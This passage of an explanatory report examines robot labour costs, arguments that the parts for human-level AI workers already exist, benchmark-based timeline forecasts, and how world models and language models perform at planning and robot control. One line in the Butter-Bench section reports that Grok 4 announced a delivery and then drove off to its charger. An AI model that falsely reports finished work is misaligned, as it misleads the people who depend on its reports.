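Hindustan Times claims that the best robot hands now match human hands in dexterity, though the roboticists in earlier sections would dispute that. There is more agreement about touch. Ludovic Righetti of New York University points out that people can easily find a grain of sand with their fingertips. Holson considers touch sensors far less advanced than cameras, more expensive and more delicate. Physical Intelligence's results suggest that cameras can replace touch more often than he thought, but a camera is of little use when a robot has to feel for a fork under soapy water.

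### What an hour of robot work costs

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, from about $82,600 in 2023 to roughly $23,000 in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. Part of that fall may reflect a shift towards smaller models such as the G1, which costs $13,500. Righetti's comparison is better because it holds the type of robot constant. A robot that cost his laboratory about $1 million in the mid-2000s has an equivalent today that costs around $50,000.

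Robots for factory work cost more. Rivière and Denain put Figure's humanoid at $130,000, and Agility sells Digit for $200,000. The buyer also pays for installation, training on the site's own tasks, safety equipment and repairs. Historically, a robot's price has been well under half the total cost of putting it to work, according to Understanding AI.

A worked example shows what follows. All of its assumptions are invented except the purchase price, which is Righetti's.

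- The robot costs $50,000.
- Putting it to work costs another $50,000, including repairs.
- It works for 12,000 hours, which is two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year for three years.
- It does everything correctly, without supervision, and electricity is free.

The robot then costs $100,000 / 12,000, or about $8.30, for each hour it works. But an employer pays for finished work, so the useful figure is the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

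cost per human-equivalent hour = total cost / (working hours × speed relative to a person)

At a quarter of human speed, the robot needs four hours for one hour of human work, and the cost rises to about $33.

| Working hours in the robot's life | Human speed | 60% of human speed | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | $17 | $28 | $67 | $167 |
| 12,000 | $8 | $14 | $33 | $83 |
| 20,000 | $5 | $8 | $20 | $50 |

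If a kitchen worker costs the employer $20 an hour, a robot that lasts 12,000 hours must reach about 42% of human speed to be cheaper. DYNA's napkin-folding robot would be fast enough, but most of the robots in Holson's competition, at a tenth to a quarter of human speed, would not. If a robot has to cool for 10 minutes after every 15 minutes of work, it works for only 7,200 of those 12,000 hours. At quarter speed, that raises the cost of the work a person does in an hour from $33 to $56.

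Cheaper robots help less than one might expect. Even if the manufacturer gave the robot away, the other $50,000 would still come to about $17 per human-equivalent hour at quarter speed. Supervision can easily cost more than the robot. If a technician paid $30 an hour looks after five robots, that adds $6 to the cost of each robot's hour, or $24 per human-equivalent hour at quarter speed. The invoice agent's savings disappeared in the same way when a person had to spend too long checking its work.

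Agility's prices for its Digit robot allow a check against a real product. Infobae reports that a customer can rent a Digit for $25,000 on delivery and $8,500 a month, or $331,000 over three years. Buying one, with deployment and a yearly subscription, costs $328,000. Over 12,000 hours of operation, either option costs about $28 for the work a person does in an hour if Digit is as fast as a person, and about $55 if it is half as fast. Agility also charges $500,000 for a trial at the customer's site. That would be hard to justify for a single robot, but spread over 1,000 robots it adds only $500 to each.

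Black notes that a year's rent is about $100,000, less than the $125,000 Agility spent on materials for each robot of the previous generation. Three years' rent would more than cover the materials, but Agility also has to pay for assembly, repairs and staff. The rent may therefore have to rise unless production costs fall. They probably will fall if the company approaches its factory's capacity of 10,000 robots a year.

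A robot's slowness matters much less in a home, because nobody waits for it. Neo rents for $500 a month. If it did chores each day that would take a person an hour, the household would pay about $17 per hour of work saved, even if the robot took all afternoon. Rivière and Denain estimate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years in a household that now pays a cleaner $175 a week. They think a robot at that price would have a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. Neo already sells at that price, but 1X has not shown that Neo can do this work on its own.

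## Why do some people think the necessary parts already exist?

The agents and humanoids on sale in late 2026 can't do a clerk's or a kitchen worker's whole job. Many people still expect them to within a few years, partly because every ability a worker needs seems to exist in some system already. Language models can reason through a problem, other models can predict how a scene will change, and a humanoid can carry a box. According to this "component argument", developers only have to improve the parts and put them together.

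### The argument and the people behind it

The version below is a reconstruction, because the people who make these claims rarely make all of them together.

1. A worker at human level needs a world model (a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action), deliberate reasoning, a body, and a supply of experience to learn from.
2. Each of these exists in an early form.
3. Each is improving fast.
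4. Combining them is engineering and requires no new scientific idea.
5. Human-level workers are therefore near.

An office agent needs no body, so for the invoice clerk's job the list has only three items.

The list comes largely from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. LeCun (2022) presented a modular design for autonomous AI in a talk that April, and a position paper followed. In the paper's abstract, which Benzon reproduces in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could plan at several time scales.

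Dawid and LeCun (2023) summarise the design in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts where each would lead, and a cost module scores the results. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. The system chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost. A kitchen robot built this way would predict that putting a heavy pan on top of glasses would break them, so it would put the pan somewhere else.

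Dawid and LeCun compare the reasoning in this design to the slow, deliberate thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2, as opposed to the fast, automatic System 1. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, had already taken up the same idea. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) thought that researchers still lacked some of the main principles behind human-level performance. More data and computing power were "important but insufficient", and deep learning also needed new inductive biases, which are assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some solutions to others. One example is the assumption that each thing depends directly on only a few others.

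Neither design includes a body. Robot makers add that part, and much of the emphasis on experience also comes from them. Wang He of Galbot makes his 2028 date depend on training data and robot models. Unitree's founder thinks the AI models are what's missing, which implies that he thinks the bodies are nearly good enough. Alex Gajewski of Pantograph comes closest to saying that the parts exist, though he says the hard part, reliable dexterity, is still to come.

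*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a written debate between Tsvi and Abram. By Tsvi's account, Abram puts the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. As evidence of fast improvement, Abram first pointed to the rise from GPT-2 in 2019, which he thought wrote like a middle-school pupil, to Claude 3 Opus in 2024, which he put at graduate level. Tsvi replied that these models learn from text that people wrote, so their progress might level off within the human range. Abram accepted that this defeats a simple extrapolation from past progress.

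He still expects progress to continue, because developers have already changed their training methods twice to get past earlier limits. A model that only learns to predict text can at best match that text. From 2022, companies also trained models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. From 2024, they let models attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforced the reasoning that worked, so human judgement no longer sets the limit on those problems. This is a better argument than the school grades, but it is strongest for work that a program can check, which is only part of the clerk's job.

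Some people in both fields think only engineering remains. In 2024, Aschenbrenner listed onboarding, computer use and longer thinking as what GPT-4 lacked to become an office agent, and his forecast of about 2027 assumes that developers can supply all three. LeCun says that "a lot of people in AI" think they already have the right paradigm and only need to scale it up, but he disagrees with them.

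### Why LeCun's list gives no date

LeCun has kept his list much the same. In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn world models from their senses, remember, plan, reason, and are safe by design. He also advised researchers not to work on language models. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. But he thinks this requires "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and he dismisses the idea that a small team working in secret could get there within a few years. He says new scientific ideas can take five to thirty years to change an industry.

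A person can therefore accept the whole list and still expect the kitchen robot in 2028 or in 2050. The list describes the parts a finished system needs, but the date depends on whether present methods can produce them.

LeCun thinks language models can't, for two main reasons. The first is that they learn mostly from text, and he thinks the methods that work on text are a poor fit for video and other noisy signals. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he called language models almost useless for such signals and said this is why nobody has a domestic robot. His second reason is that a plain language model writes its answer piece by piece without searching among alternatives. Some newer systems generate many answers and pick the best, which he calls a very primitive form of search.

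The evidence supports him only in part. When Physical Intelligence attempted Holson's household tasks, a model trained only on images and text failed completely, while one that had also been trained on robots succeeded about half the time, so robot data may have been what the first model lacked. His case has weakened in software. Dawid and LeCun wrote in 2023 that most machine-learning systems "cannot reason or plan", but METR has since measured a model that completes about half of software tasks lasting 16 hours. Even if that model does not plan, it works well enough for many jobs.

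LeCun also has money at stake. He left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which is developing world models and has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). In his talk at Brown that April, he said the AI industry was spending hundreds of billions on the assumption that language models would reach human-level intelligence, and he called this "complete BS". His stake doesn't explain this view, which he held for years before he founded the company, but he isn't a neutral judge of a competing method.

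### How hard is it to combine the parts?

Goyal and Bengio wrote that how to combine their proposed biases efficiently in a single system "remains an open question". Five years later, *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of research on robots that handle objects, describes a similar difficulty. Several groups have built two-level systems, in which the lower level makes short-term predictions and reacts quickly while the higher level plans. These systems are harder to train and use more computing power. Their designers also have to decide which goals belong to which level, and the survey says this "remains challenging".

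In the kitchen, the planner might plan to stack the plates before carrying them. Whether that works depends on how greasy the plates are, which the lower level detects only when it grips them. If the planner never receives that information, it will keep making plans that the hands can't carry out, but if it receives everything, it has too much detail to plan far ahead. Two parts that each work well in a laboratory can therefore perform badly together.

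The problem may not need a scientific breakthrough. Engineers often solve such problems by trying many arrangements, and they can avoid some of them by training one network to do the work of several parts. A vision-language-action model already combines seeing, following instructions and moving in this way. Language models also gained deliberate reasoning through further training of the same kind of network, without a separate reasoning module. LeCun would reply that this reasoning is too limited, but it at least shows that a new ability doesn't always require a separate part.

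In Tsvi's debate, a listener called Mateusz compares fixing AI's shortcomings one by one to a game of whack-a-mole, because each time somebody fixes one, another appears. Mateusz argues that anyone who expects superintelligence soon should therefore have a theory of intelligence that covers all the shortcomings in advance. Abram replies that developers can fail as often as they like, because a failed experiment wastes only time and money. Abram adds that they don't need to fix everything themselves, as long as AI becomes good enough at research to take over the work.

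His first reply shows that developers can keep going, but not how many rounds remain, and a forecast depends on that number. His second shifts the question to whether AI can do AI research without people. If it could, it might find the missing parts quickly, but so far, as METR found at Anthropic, AI mostly assists human researchers.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Some forecasters use a similar but more careful argument, in which they start from a test and ask what a system that passed it still couldn't do. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, call this method "benchmarks and gaps". To support *AI 2027*, they used it to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

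They began by forecasting when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a set of realistic engineering tasks from AI research. They set saturation at a score of 1.5, which they thought was about the level of the best human. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6. They fitted a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to past high scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

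They then listed what such a model would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024. FutureSearch's professional forecasters made their own estimates.

| Gap between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
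| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Gaps nobody has thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

*Median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.*

The sums understate the typical total, because each estimate has a long upper tail. Lifland's 80% range for vague instructions, for example, runs from 0.8 to 45 months. In the model, though, better AI speeds up the research that closes the later gaps, which shortens the calendar time. The median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch moved its date to November 2033 after allowing for influences outside the model, as *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains. Lifland revised his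 inputs in May 2025, a month after publication, which moved his median from this method to 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2095.

The table shows where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch was more optimistic than the other two about long tasks, for which METR's data provide a trend. Its total is still 32 months longer than Lifland's, and nearly all of the difference comes from large codebases, vague instructions and gaps nobody has thought of. Lifland and Jurkovic say they estimated these three much less rigorously. The forecasters broadly agreed where they had good data and relied on judgement elsewhere.

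*Comments on AI 2027* makes the more basic criticism that the method has a poor record. People have weak intuitions about which abilities a task requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. Someone replying on the same page argues that with earlier benchmarks it was usually clearer in advance that a perfect score would leave AI far from the goal, but concedes that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess. Adding time for unknown gaps is a sensible precaution, though nobody can know whether 5.5 months is the right amount.

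The estimates may also be too low because the gaps left on the list are the ones where progress is hardest to measure. Once someone can measure a gap well, it becomes a benchmark, and developers improve fastest at what they can measure. Progress on the remaining gaps may therefore be slowest, and recent gains on benchmarks are a poor guide to how fast those gaps will close.

The AI Futures Project did not use the benchmarks and gaps method in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which combined three others, but the approach would still be useful for office work. A forecast for the invoice desk could start from AutomationBench. An agent with a perfect score might still forget what a supplier promised three weeks ago, believe a bad excuse, or fail to notice which of its own entries are doubtful. A forecaster would have to estimate how long each of these problems would take to fix, with very little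 data.

### What does the list leave out?

Critics of short timelines often name four missing abilities: continual learning, data efficiency, hierarchical planning and reliability. Some of these overlap with the components that proponents say already exist, but the critics are describing what today's systems do badly.

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from its work. A clerk who is told once that a supplier always invoices in the wrong currency will remember it, but a language model's network normally stops changing when its training ends. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests for continual learning as one of ten mental abilities taken from a well-established theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a score of 100 means that an AI matches a well-educated adult.

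| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving them accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, while the score for storing memories stayed at zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points hides such a deficit. Reynolds makes the same point with an example in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025). A system that scores 90% on speed gets nine points, but it's doubtful whether anything that can't retain new information should count as generally intelligent. Developers work around the problem by giving the model a very long text to read or a store of notes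 to search, which Reynolds regards as faked persistence. This workaround may be good enough for much of the work at the invoice desk, since "this supplier uses the wrong currency" fits easily into a note, but a feel for which excuses are false is harder to write down. The scores are also a year old, and later models may do better.

Data efficiency is the ability to learn from few examples. Dawid and LeCun note that a person learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need vastly more footage. Abram answers this with the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained language models on about as much text as a child encounters and reached the level of GPT-2. This shows that the inefficiency can be reduced, but GPT-2 was a weak model by today's standards. Physical Intelligence needed only a few hours of recordings per task, which is probably more encouraging for employers.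 Those hours were enough only because the model could build on its earlier training, much as a new kitchen worker builds on years of handling plates.

Hierarchical planning means breaking a large goal into smaller ones at several levels, from clearing the kitchen down to moving a finger. Dawid and LeCun treat it as an unsolved problem separate from world models and reasoning. People often leave it out when they shorten LeCun's list to "deliberate reasoning", so the argument that the necessary parts already exist makes his list look closer to complete than he thinks it is.

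Reliability is a property of the whole system, and you can't tell from a list of parts whether the system will be reliable. Failures in separate parts compound, just as failures in the steps of processing an invoice do, so early versions of all four parts could exist for years before anyone would use the robot in place of a worker.

Even the two lists together may be incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Tsvi doubts that any short list could be complete. He thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that researchers have only a few so far. Nobody can test that claim yet, but there is also no theory of intelligence that would show a list of four or ten items to be complete.

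### Does the slowest part set the date?

Lifland and Jurkovic add up their gaps because they defined each milestone to be harder than the one before. Different teams can develop a body and a world model at the same time, so those delays overlap. But if a robot worker needs every part, it can't arrive before the last one is ready.

For independent parts, the chance that all are ready by a given year is the product of the separate chances:

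P(all ready) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the robot needs four parts, and each independently has an 80% chance of being ready by 2030, the chance that all four will be ready is only 41% (0.8⁴). If it also needs a fifth part with a 50% chance, such as continual learning, the figure falls to 20%. For the clerk's three parts, at 80% each, the chance is 51%.

Median dates are even more misleading. If each of the four parts has a median date of 2030, the chance that all are ready by the end of that year is 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16. The chance that all four are ready reaches one half only when each part has an 84% chance of being ready. If the forecast for each part is a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of three years, they each reach 84% in 2033.

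The main reply is that the parts aren't independent. If the same training method improves all of them, they will tend to all arrive early or all arrive late. In an invented example, the method has a 75% chance of continuing to work. If it does, each of the four parts has a 95% chance of being ready by 2030, and if it doesn't, each has a 35% chance. Every part still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of having all four rises to 61%. The fifth part has a 60% chance if the method keeps working and a 20% chance if it doesn't, which is again 50% overall.

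| Relation between the parts | Four parts at 80% | With a fifth at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 20% |
| Partly correlated, as in the example | 61% | 37% |
| As correlated as possible | 80% | 50% |

The chance of getting all the parts can't be higher than the chance of getting the least likely one, however strongly they are correlated. If the list leaves out something difficult, correlation among the other parts doesn't help much.

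How correlated the parts are is an empirical question. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten scores from Hendrycks and colleagues rose, some by a lot, and three didn't change. This suggests that a strong common cause affects most of the parts but not all, though two models are a small sample. The correlation is probably weaker for robots. Better training methods improve the planner and may improve the control of the hands, but motors, batteries and wiring depend on other industries that progress at their own pace.

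The other reply is that a strong general model can make a part unnecessary. This has already happened on a small scale, when cameras did the work of the force sensors that Holson had thought necessary. Abram makes a similar argument about AI as a whole. He thinks models can lag behind people in many ways and still speed up research if they have a few key abilities.

Using some abilities to make up for a weakness in another is more plausible in the clerk's job than in the kitchen worker's. An office agent with a poor memory can keep notes, and one that can't judge an excuse can ask a colleague, as long as it doesn't ask too often. A robot with a better planner could make fewer trips and choose easier grips, but it would still need hands that can hold wet plates and motors that can run for a whole shift.

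## What do world models and deliberate reasoning add?

World models and deliberate reasoning both let a machine look ahead before it acts. A robot that could foresee the result of a movement would make fewer mistakes in a kitchen it had never seen. A world model can predict the next few seconds of a fairly familiar scene, while a language model can plan a longer job, including what to wash first. Neither has yet made robots reliable at handling objects. But in autumn 2026 general language models became much better at controlling robot arms, and some people in robotics now think those models could overtake the ones built for robots.

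### How a world model chooses an action

Suppose a robot has to slide a plate along a counter to a spot beside the dishwasher. With a world model, it can choose its movements in five steps:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers that represents the scene. It turns a picture of the goal, the plate beside the dishwasher, into a similar list.
2. A planning program proposes many possible sequences of actions.
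3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the scene after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the scene after the next action, and so on to the end.
4. The program compares each predicted ending with the goal and picks the sequence that comes closest.
5. The robot carries out the first action of that sequence, takes a new picture and starts again.

In symbols, if E is the encoder and F is the world model, then

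z₀ = E(current image), g = E(goal image)

zₖ₊₁ = F(zₖ, aₖ)

and the program looks for the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that make d(zₙ, g) as small as possible, where d measures the distance between two lists of numbers.

As a simple example, suppose the robot represents the scene by one number, the plate's position in centimetres. The plate is at 0 and the goal is at 30. At each step the robot can push the plate 10 cm to the right, push it 10 cm to the left, or wait. It plans three steps ahead, so there are 3³ = 27 possible sequences. The robot predicts that three pushes to the right will bring the plate to 30, so it makes the first push. But the counter is wet, and the plate slides to 14 instead of 10. From there, three more pushes would end at 44, two at 34 and one at 24. Two pushes would end closest to the goal, so the robot now plans two pushes and a wait, correcting for the wet counter without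 having been told about it.

A real arm has many joints that can each move by any amount, so the program can't try every plan. Even with only three actions to choose from at each step, there are about 3.5 billion possible 20-step plans. The program instead tries a limited number, keeps the best and then tries similar ones.

### Planner, simulator or controller

Meta's V-JEPA 2 plans in roughly this way. It predicts the lists of numbers rather than the images, so it needn't predict details that have no effect on where the plate ends up, such as each bubble in the washing-up water.

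Nvidia's Cosmos models generate video of how a scene might develop, and developers can have robots practise in it. Hindustan Times describes a world model as in effect an interactive video, and reports that Wayve and Waymo already use world models to prepare self-driving cars for outlandish situations. A world model can learn some of the messy detail of real life from recordings, whereas programmers have to add each hazard, such as a kerb to trip over, to an ordinary simulator.

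DreamZero, also from Nvidia, controls the robot directly by predicting the next moments of video together with the movements that would produce them, so it doesn't have to compare hundreds of plans. Epoch AI lists controllers based on world models as one of the main types of robot model, alongside vision-language-action models. These controllers can compete with the best robot models. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that a Cosmos model led the RoboArena leaderboard with 1,881 points until a model from the Chinese company Spirit AI scored 1,924 two days later. The scores are so close that they give little reason to prefer one type to another.

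Wrong predictions matter less when a robot uses a world model to plan than when it trains inside one. While planning, the robot gets a new image after each action and can often recover from a mistake. But a robot trained in a simulator where greasy plates never slip will carry that error into every kitchen where it works.

### Why the predictions fail

A world model learns by matching its predictions to recorded examples, but this training doesn't ensure that it will be right about scenes unlike them. If every plate in the recordings was dry, the model will probably predict that a greasy plate will stay in a robot's grip too. Hindustan Times reports that world models struggle outside their training data, and that someone eventually has to gather the missing information in the real world.

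Planning can make these errors worse. The program searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted ending, and sometimes a sequence ranks first only because the model is wrong about it. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the arm can pass through the corner of a shelf. The program will choose that route because it is the shortest, so the error will appear often in plans even if the model rarely makes it.

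Errors also accumulate, because each prediction starts from the one before. In an invented example, every step adds 1 cm of error and enlarges the existing error by 10%, since a plate that is already off course will touch things in the wrong places. After n steps the error is

(1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1 cm

which is 3.3 cm after three steps, 16 cm after ten and 57 cm after twenty. A new picture corrects the robot's estimate of where things are now, so frequent replanning works well for short tasks. It does nothing for the far end of a long plan. A kitchen worker has to think an hour ahead, and no robot can do that a few centimetres at a time. Developers use language models for it instead, because they can plan in steps such as "soak the roasting pan".

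### Deliberate reasoning and its price in time

A language model uses a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it can use more computation and can try an approach, check it and drop it. Developers can therefore get better answers by letting the model take longer.

GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 69% on the simulated office tasks of AutomationBench in September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The best score in July was 48.6%. Reasoning is only one possible cause of that gain. The delay it adds matters little in an office, where an accounts department would hardly notice if an agent took a minute longer over an invoice. A kitchen worker can also take more than a second to decide whether to soak the pan before or after wiping the tables.

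Deliberate reasoning is too slow for controlling fast movements. A glass that slides off a 90 cm counter hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds for each decision when they reasoned at length. Even without reasoning, current models make only 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, while keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83, or 200 to 400 times as many.

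Longer reasoning did little to improve the quality of the movements either, even when the researchers paused the simulation while the model reasoned. Most differences were within the margin of error, and the newer models got worse at simple control tasks when allowed to reason longer. In navigation, Claude Mythos Preview's score rose from 40 out of 100 at the low reasoning setting to 54 at the maximum, while Opus 4.6's scores stayed within a 2.6-point range. These results make sense if reasoning helps a robot choose a route but doesn't help it keep its balance or hold a cup.

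### Two-speed control

The usual solution is to have a slow model plan and a fast one move the body. People in the field often call these System 2 and System 1, after Kahneman. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the approach to SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022. When asked to clean up a spill, SayCan's language model broke the job into steps, such as finding a rag and going to the spill. Other software had to turn each step into movements, which proved harder.

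In 2023 Google tried to do both with one model, RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. Its researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, until it could output gripper positions. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which the researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, and it moved the can towards her photograph. She had never appeared in the robot data, so the model must have used what it had learned from the internet to move the arm.

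But the largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It ran on four chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second. Later models are much smaller. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. Small models are faster but worse at planning and at handling new situations.

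Figure's Helix therefore has two networks. The planner, a language model with 7 billion parameters, interprets the instruction and the scene, and a smaller, faster motor model controls the body. Nvidia's GR00T N1 has a similar design. In both systems, the planner passes a list of numbers to the motor model, and the two networks are trained together. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, the planner sends the motor model written instructions, such as "put the mug on the top shelf".

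Written instructions make it easier to replace the planner with a better one, because the motor model can stay the same. But a short sentence can't convey much about how a wet plate feels in the hand. The list of numbers can carry more detail, but the motor model is trained on one particular planner's output, so replacing the planner means retraining at least part of the system.

### Can companies develop planning and movement separately?

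The robotics researcher Théophile Gervet expects general AI companies to solve planning, which would leave robotics companies free to work on movement. Critics answer that people revise their plans as they work. For example, a kitchen worker who feels burnt sauce under the sponge leaves the pan to soak and starts on the glasses. A robot's planner would need that kind of information from its hands.

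*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planning. Its small wheeled robot, built on the base of a robot vacuum cleaner, had no arms and so needed no motor model. To deliver butter to somebody in an office, a language model chose among simple commands, such as driving a certain distance, taking a photograph or sending a message. Three people steered the same robot using a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

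| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the entrance | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one contains the butter | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 95% |

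Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of six models, though with five attempts at each task, the order of the leading models could easily be due to chance. None of the six noticed that the recipient had gone. Grok 4 announced one delivery and drove to its charger six seconds later. The robot had no hands, so poor manipulation can't explain these failures. Planning in a real building was therefore clearly unsolved in October 2025, at least for tasks that involve other people. Newer models would probably do better.

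Google had trained Gemini ER 1.5 specifically to plan for robots, but it averaged 27%, well below Google's general model. This supports Gervet, because special training for robots helped less here than starting with a stronger model, although Gemini ER 1.5 may have been built from a smaller version of Gemini.

Berman and colleagues tested how well a planner and a motor model work together by pairing language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. At each step MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. On 40 familiar tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models kept changing movements that would have worked. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own, the best language models produced some successes. A supervisor seems to be most useful when the motor model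 can't do the task alone, but most of the language models were poor at recognizing those cases. Mythos Preview, the strongest on the new tasks, intervened too often on the familiar ones.

The two kinds of model fail at different tasks in RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks from several universities. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the top score in September. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra excelled at tasks like arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised robot models were better at precision but couldn't handle the variation in meaning. A couple more precision tasks in the test might have given one of them the top score.

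Gervet's division of labour should therefore work for jobs made of steps that clearly succeed or fail, such as fetching a box from a shelf. Developers have also begun to address the critics' objection. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekâ ekrandan çıkıyor* reports that Google DeepMind's newer system, Gemini Robotics 2, can change its plan when a step fails. With the pan of burnt sauce, though, the robot would have to recognise that scrubbing is going badly while it is still scrubbing, before any step has failed.

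### Language models in control of the body

Several groups have studied how well a language model can control a robot without a specialised robot model. Performance depends heavily on what other software the language model can use.

Berman and colleagues gave twelve models control of simulated robots, including a humanoid, a robot dog and an arm. Depending on the test, the model set the force of each motor, wrote a program to control the robot, trained a new controller, or gave instructions to an existing one. The combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. When models steered the arm directly in a simulated kitchen, the best, Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 tasks (5.5%). The specialised model MolmoAct scores 86% on this test, according to Understanding Robots.

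Mythos Preview's success on a subset of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when the researchers added a cursor that the model could move over the camera image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. Much of the difficulty was evidently in judging where things were.

The researchers saw the same weakness when the models controlled a real robot dog. Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was safely to the left, then walked the dog into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door. No model managed to walk the dog one full lap of the office corridors.

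*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports better results on work closer to programming. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees who weren't roboticists tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. On the four tasks that both teams finished, such as connecting to the dog's camera, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181. In 2026, Opus 4.7 did the same four tasks alone in under ten minutes, but it still couldn't bring back the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and then knocked the ball about with little control, whereas people steering by hand learned to nudge it home by watching where it rolled and adjusting the next push. Opus 4.7 wrote code quickly but was bad at this kind of revision, which is the kind Gervet's critics have in mind.

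CaP-X, a project that tests models on writing programs for robot arms, also found that the surrounding software matters. According to *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, the best general models succeed on average in just over 30% of the tasks without special training, 56 percentage points below people. They do much better when they can call a ready-made command to pick something up than when they have to write the movement themselves. On a test with moved objects and rephrased instructions, the project's agent scored 18%, while the best specialised model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, scored 13% and two others scored zero. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* adds that the agent beat π0.5 on the rephrased instructions but did about as well when only the positions changed. So the specialised models lose most of their advantage outside the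 conditions they were trained for, but the agent's 18% success rate is also too low to be useful to an employer.

In the most recent of these tests, in November 2026, Artificial Analysis put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1. It had previewed a similar test with real robot arms a month earlier. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. A separate controller kept the robot balanced.

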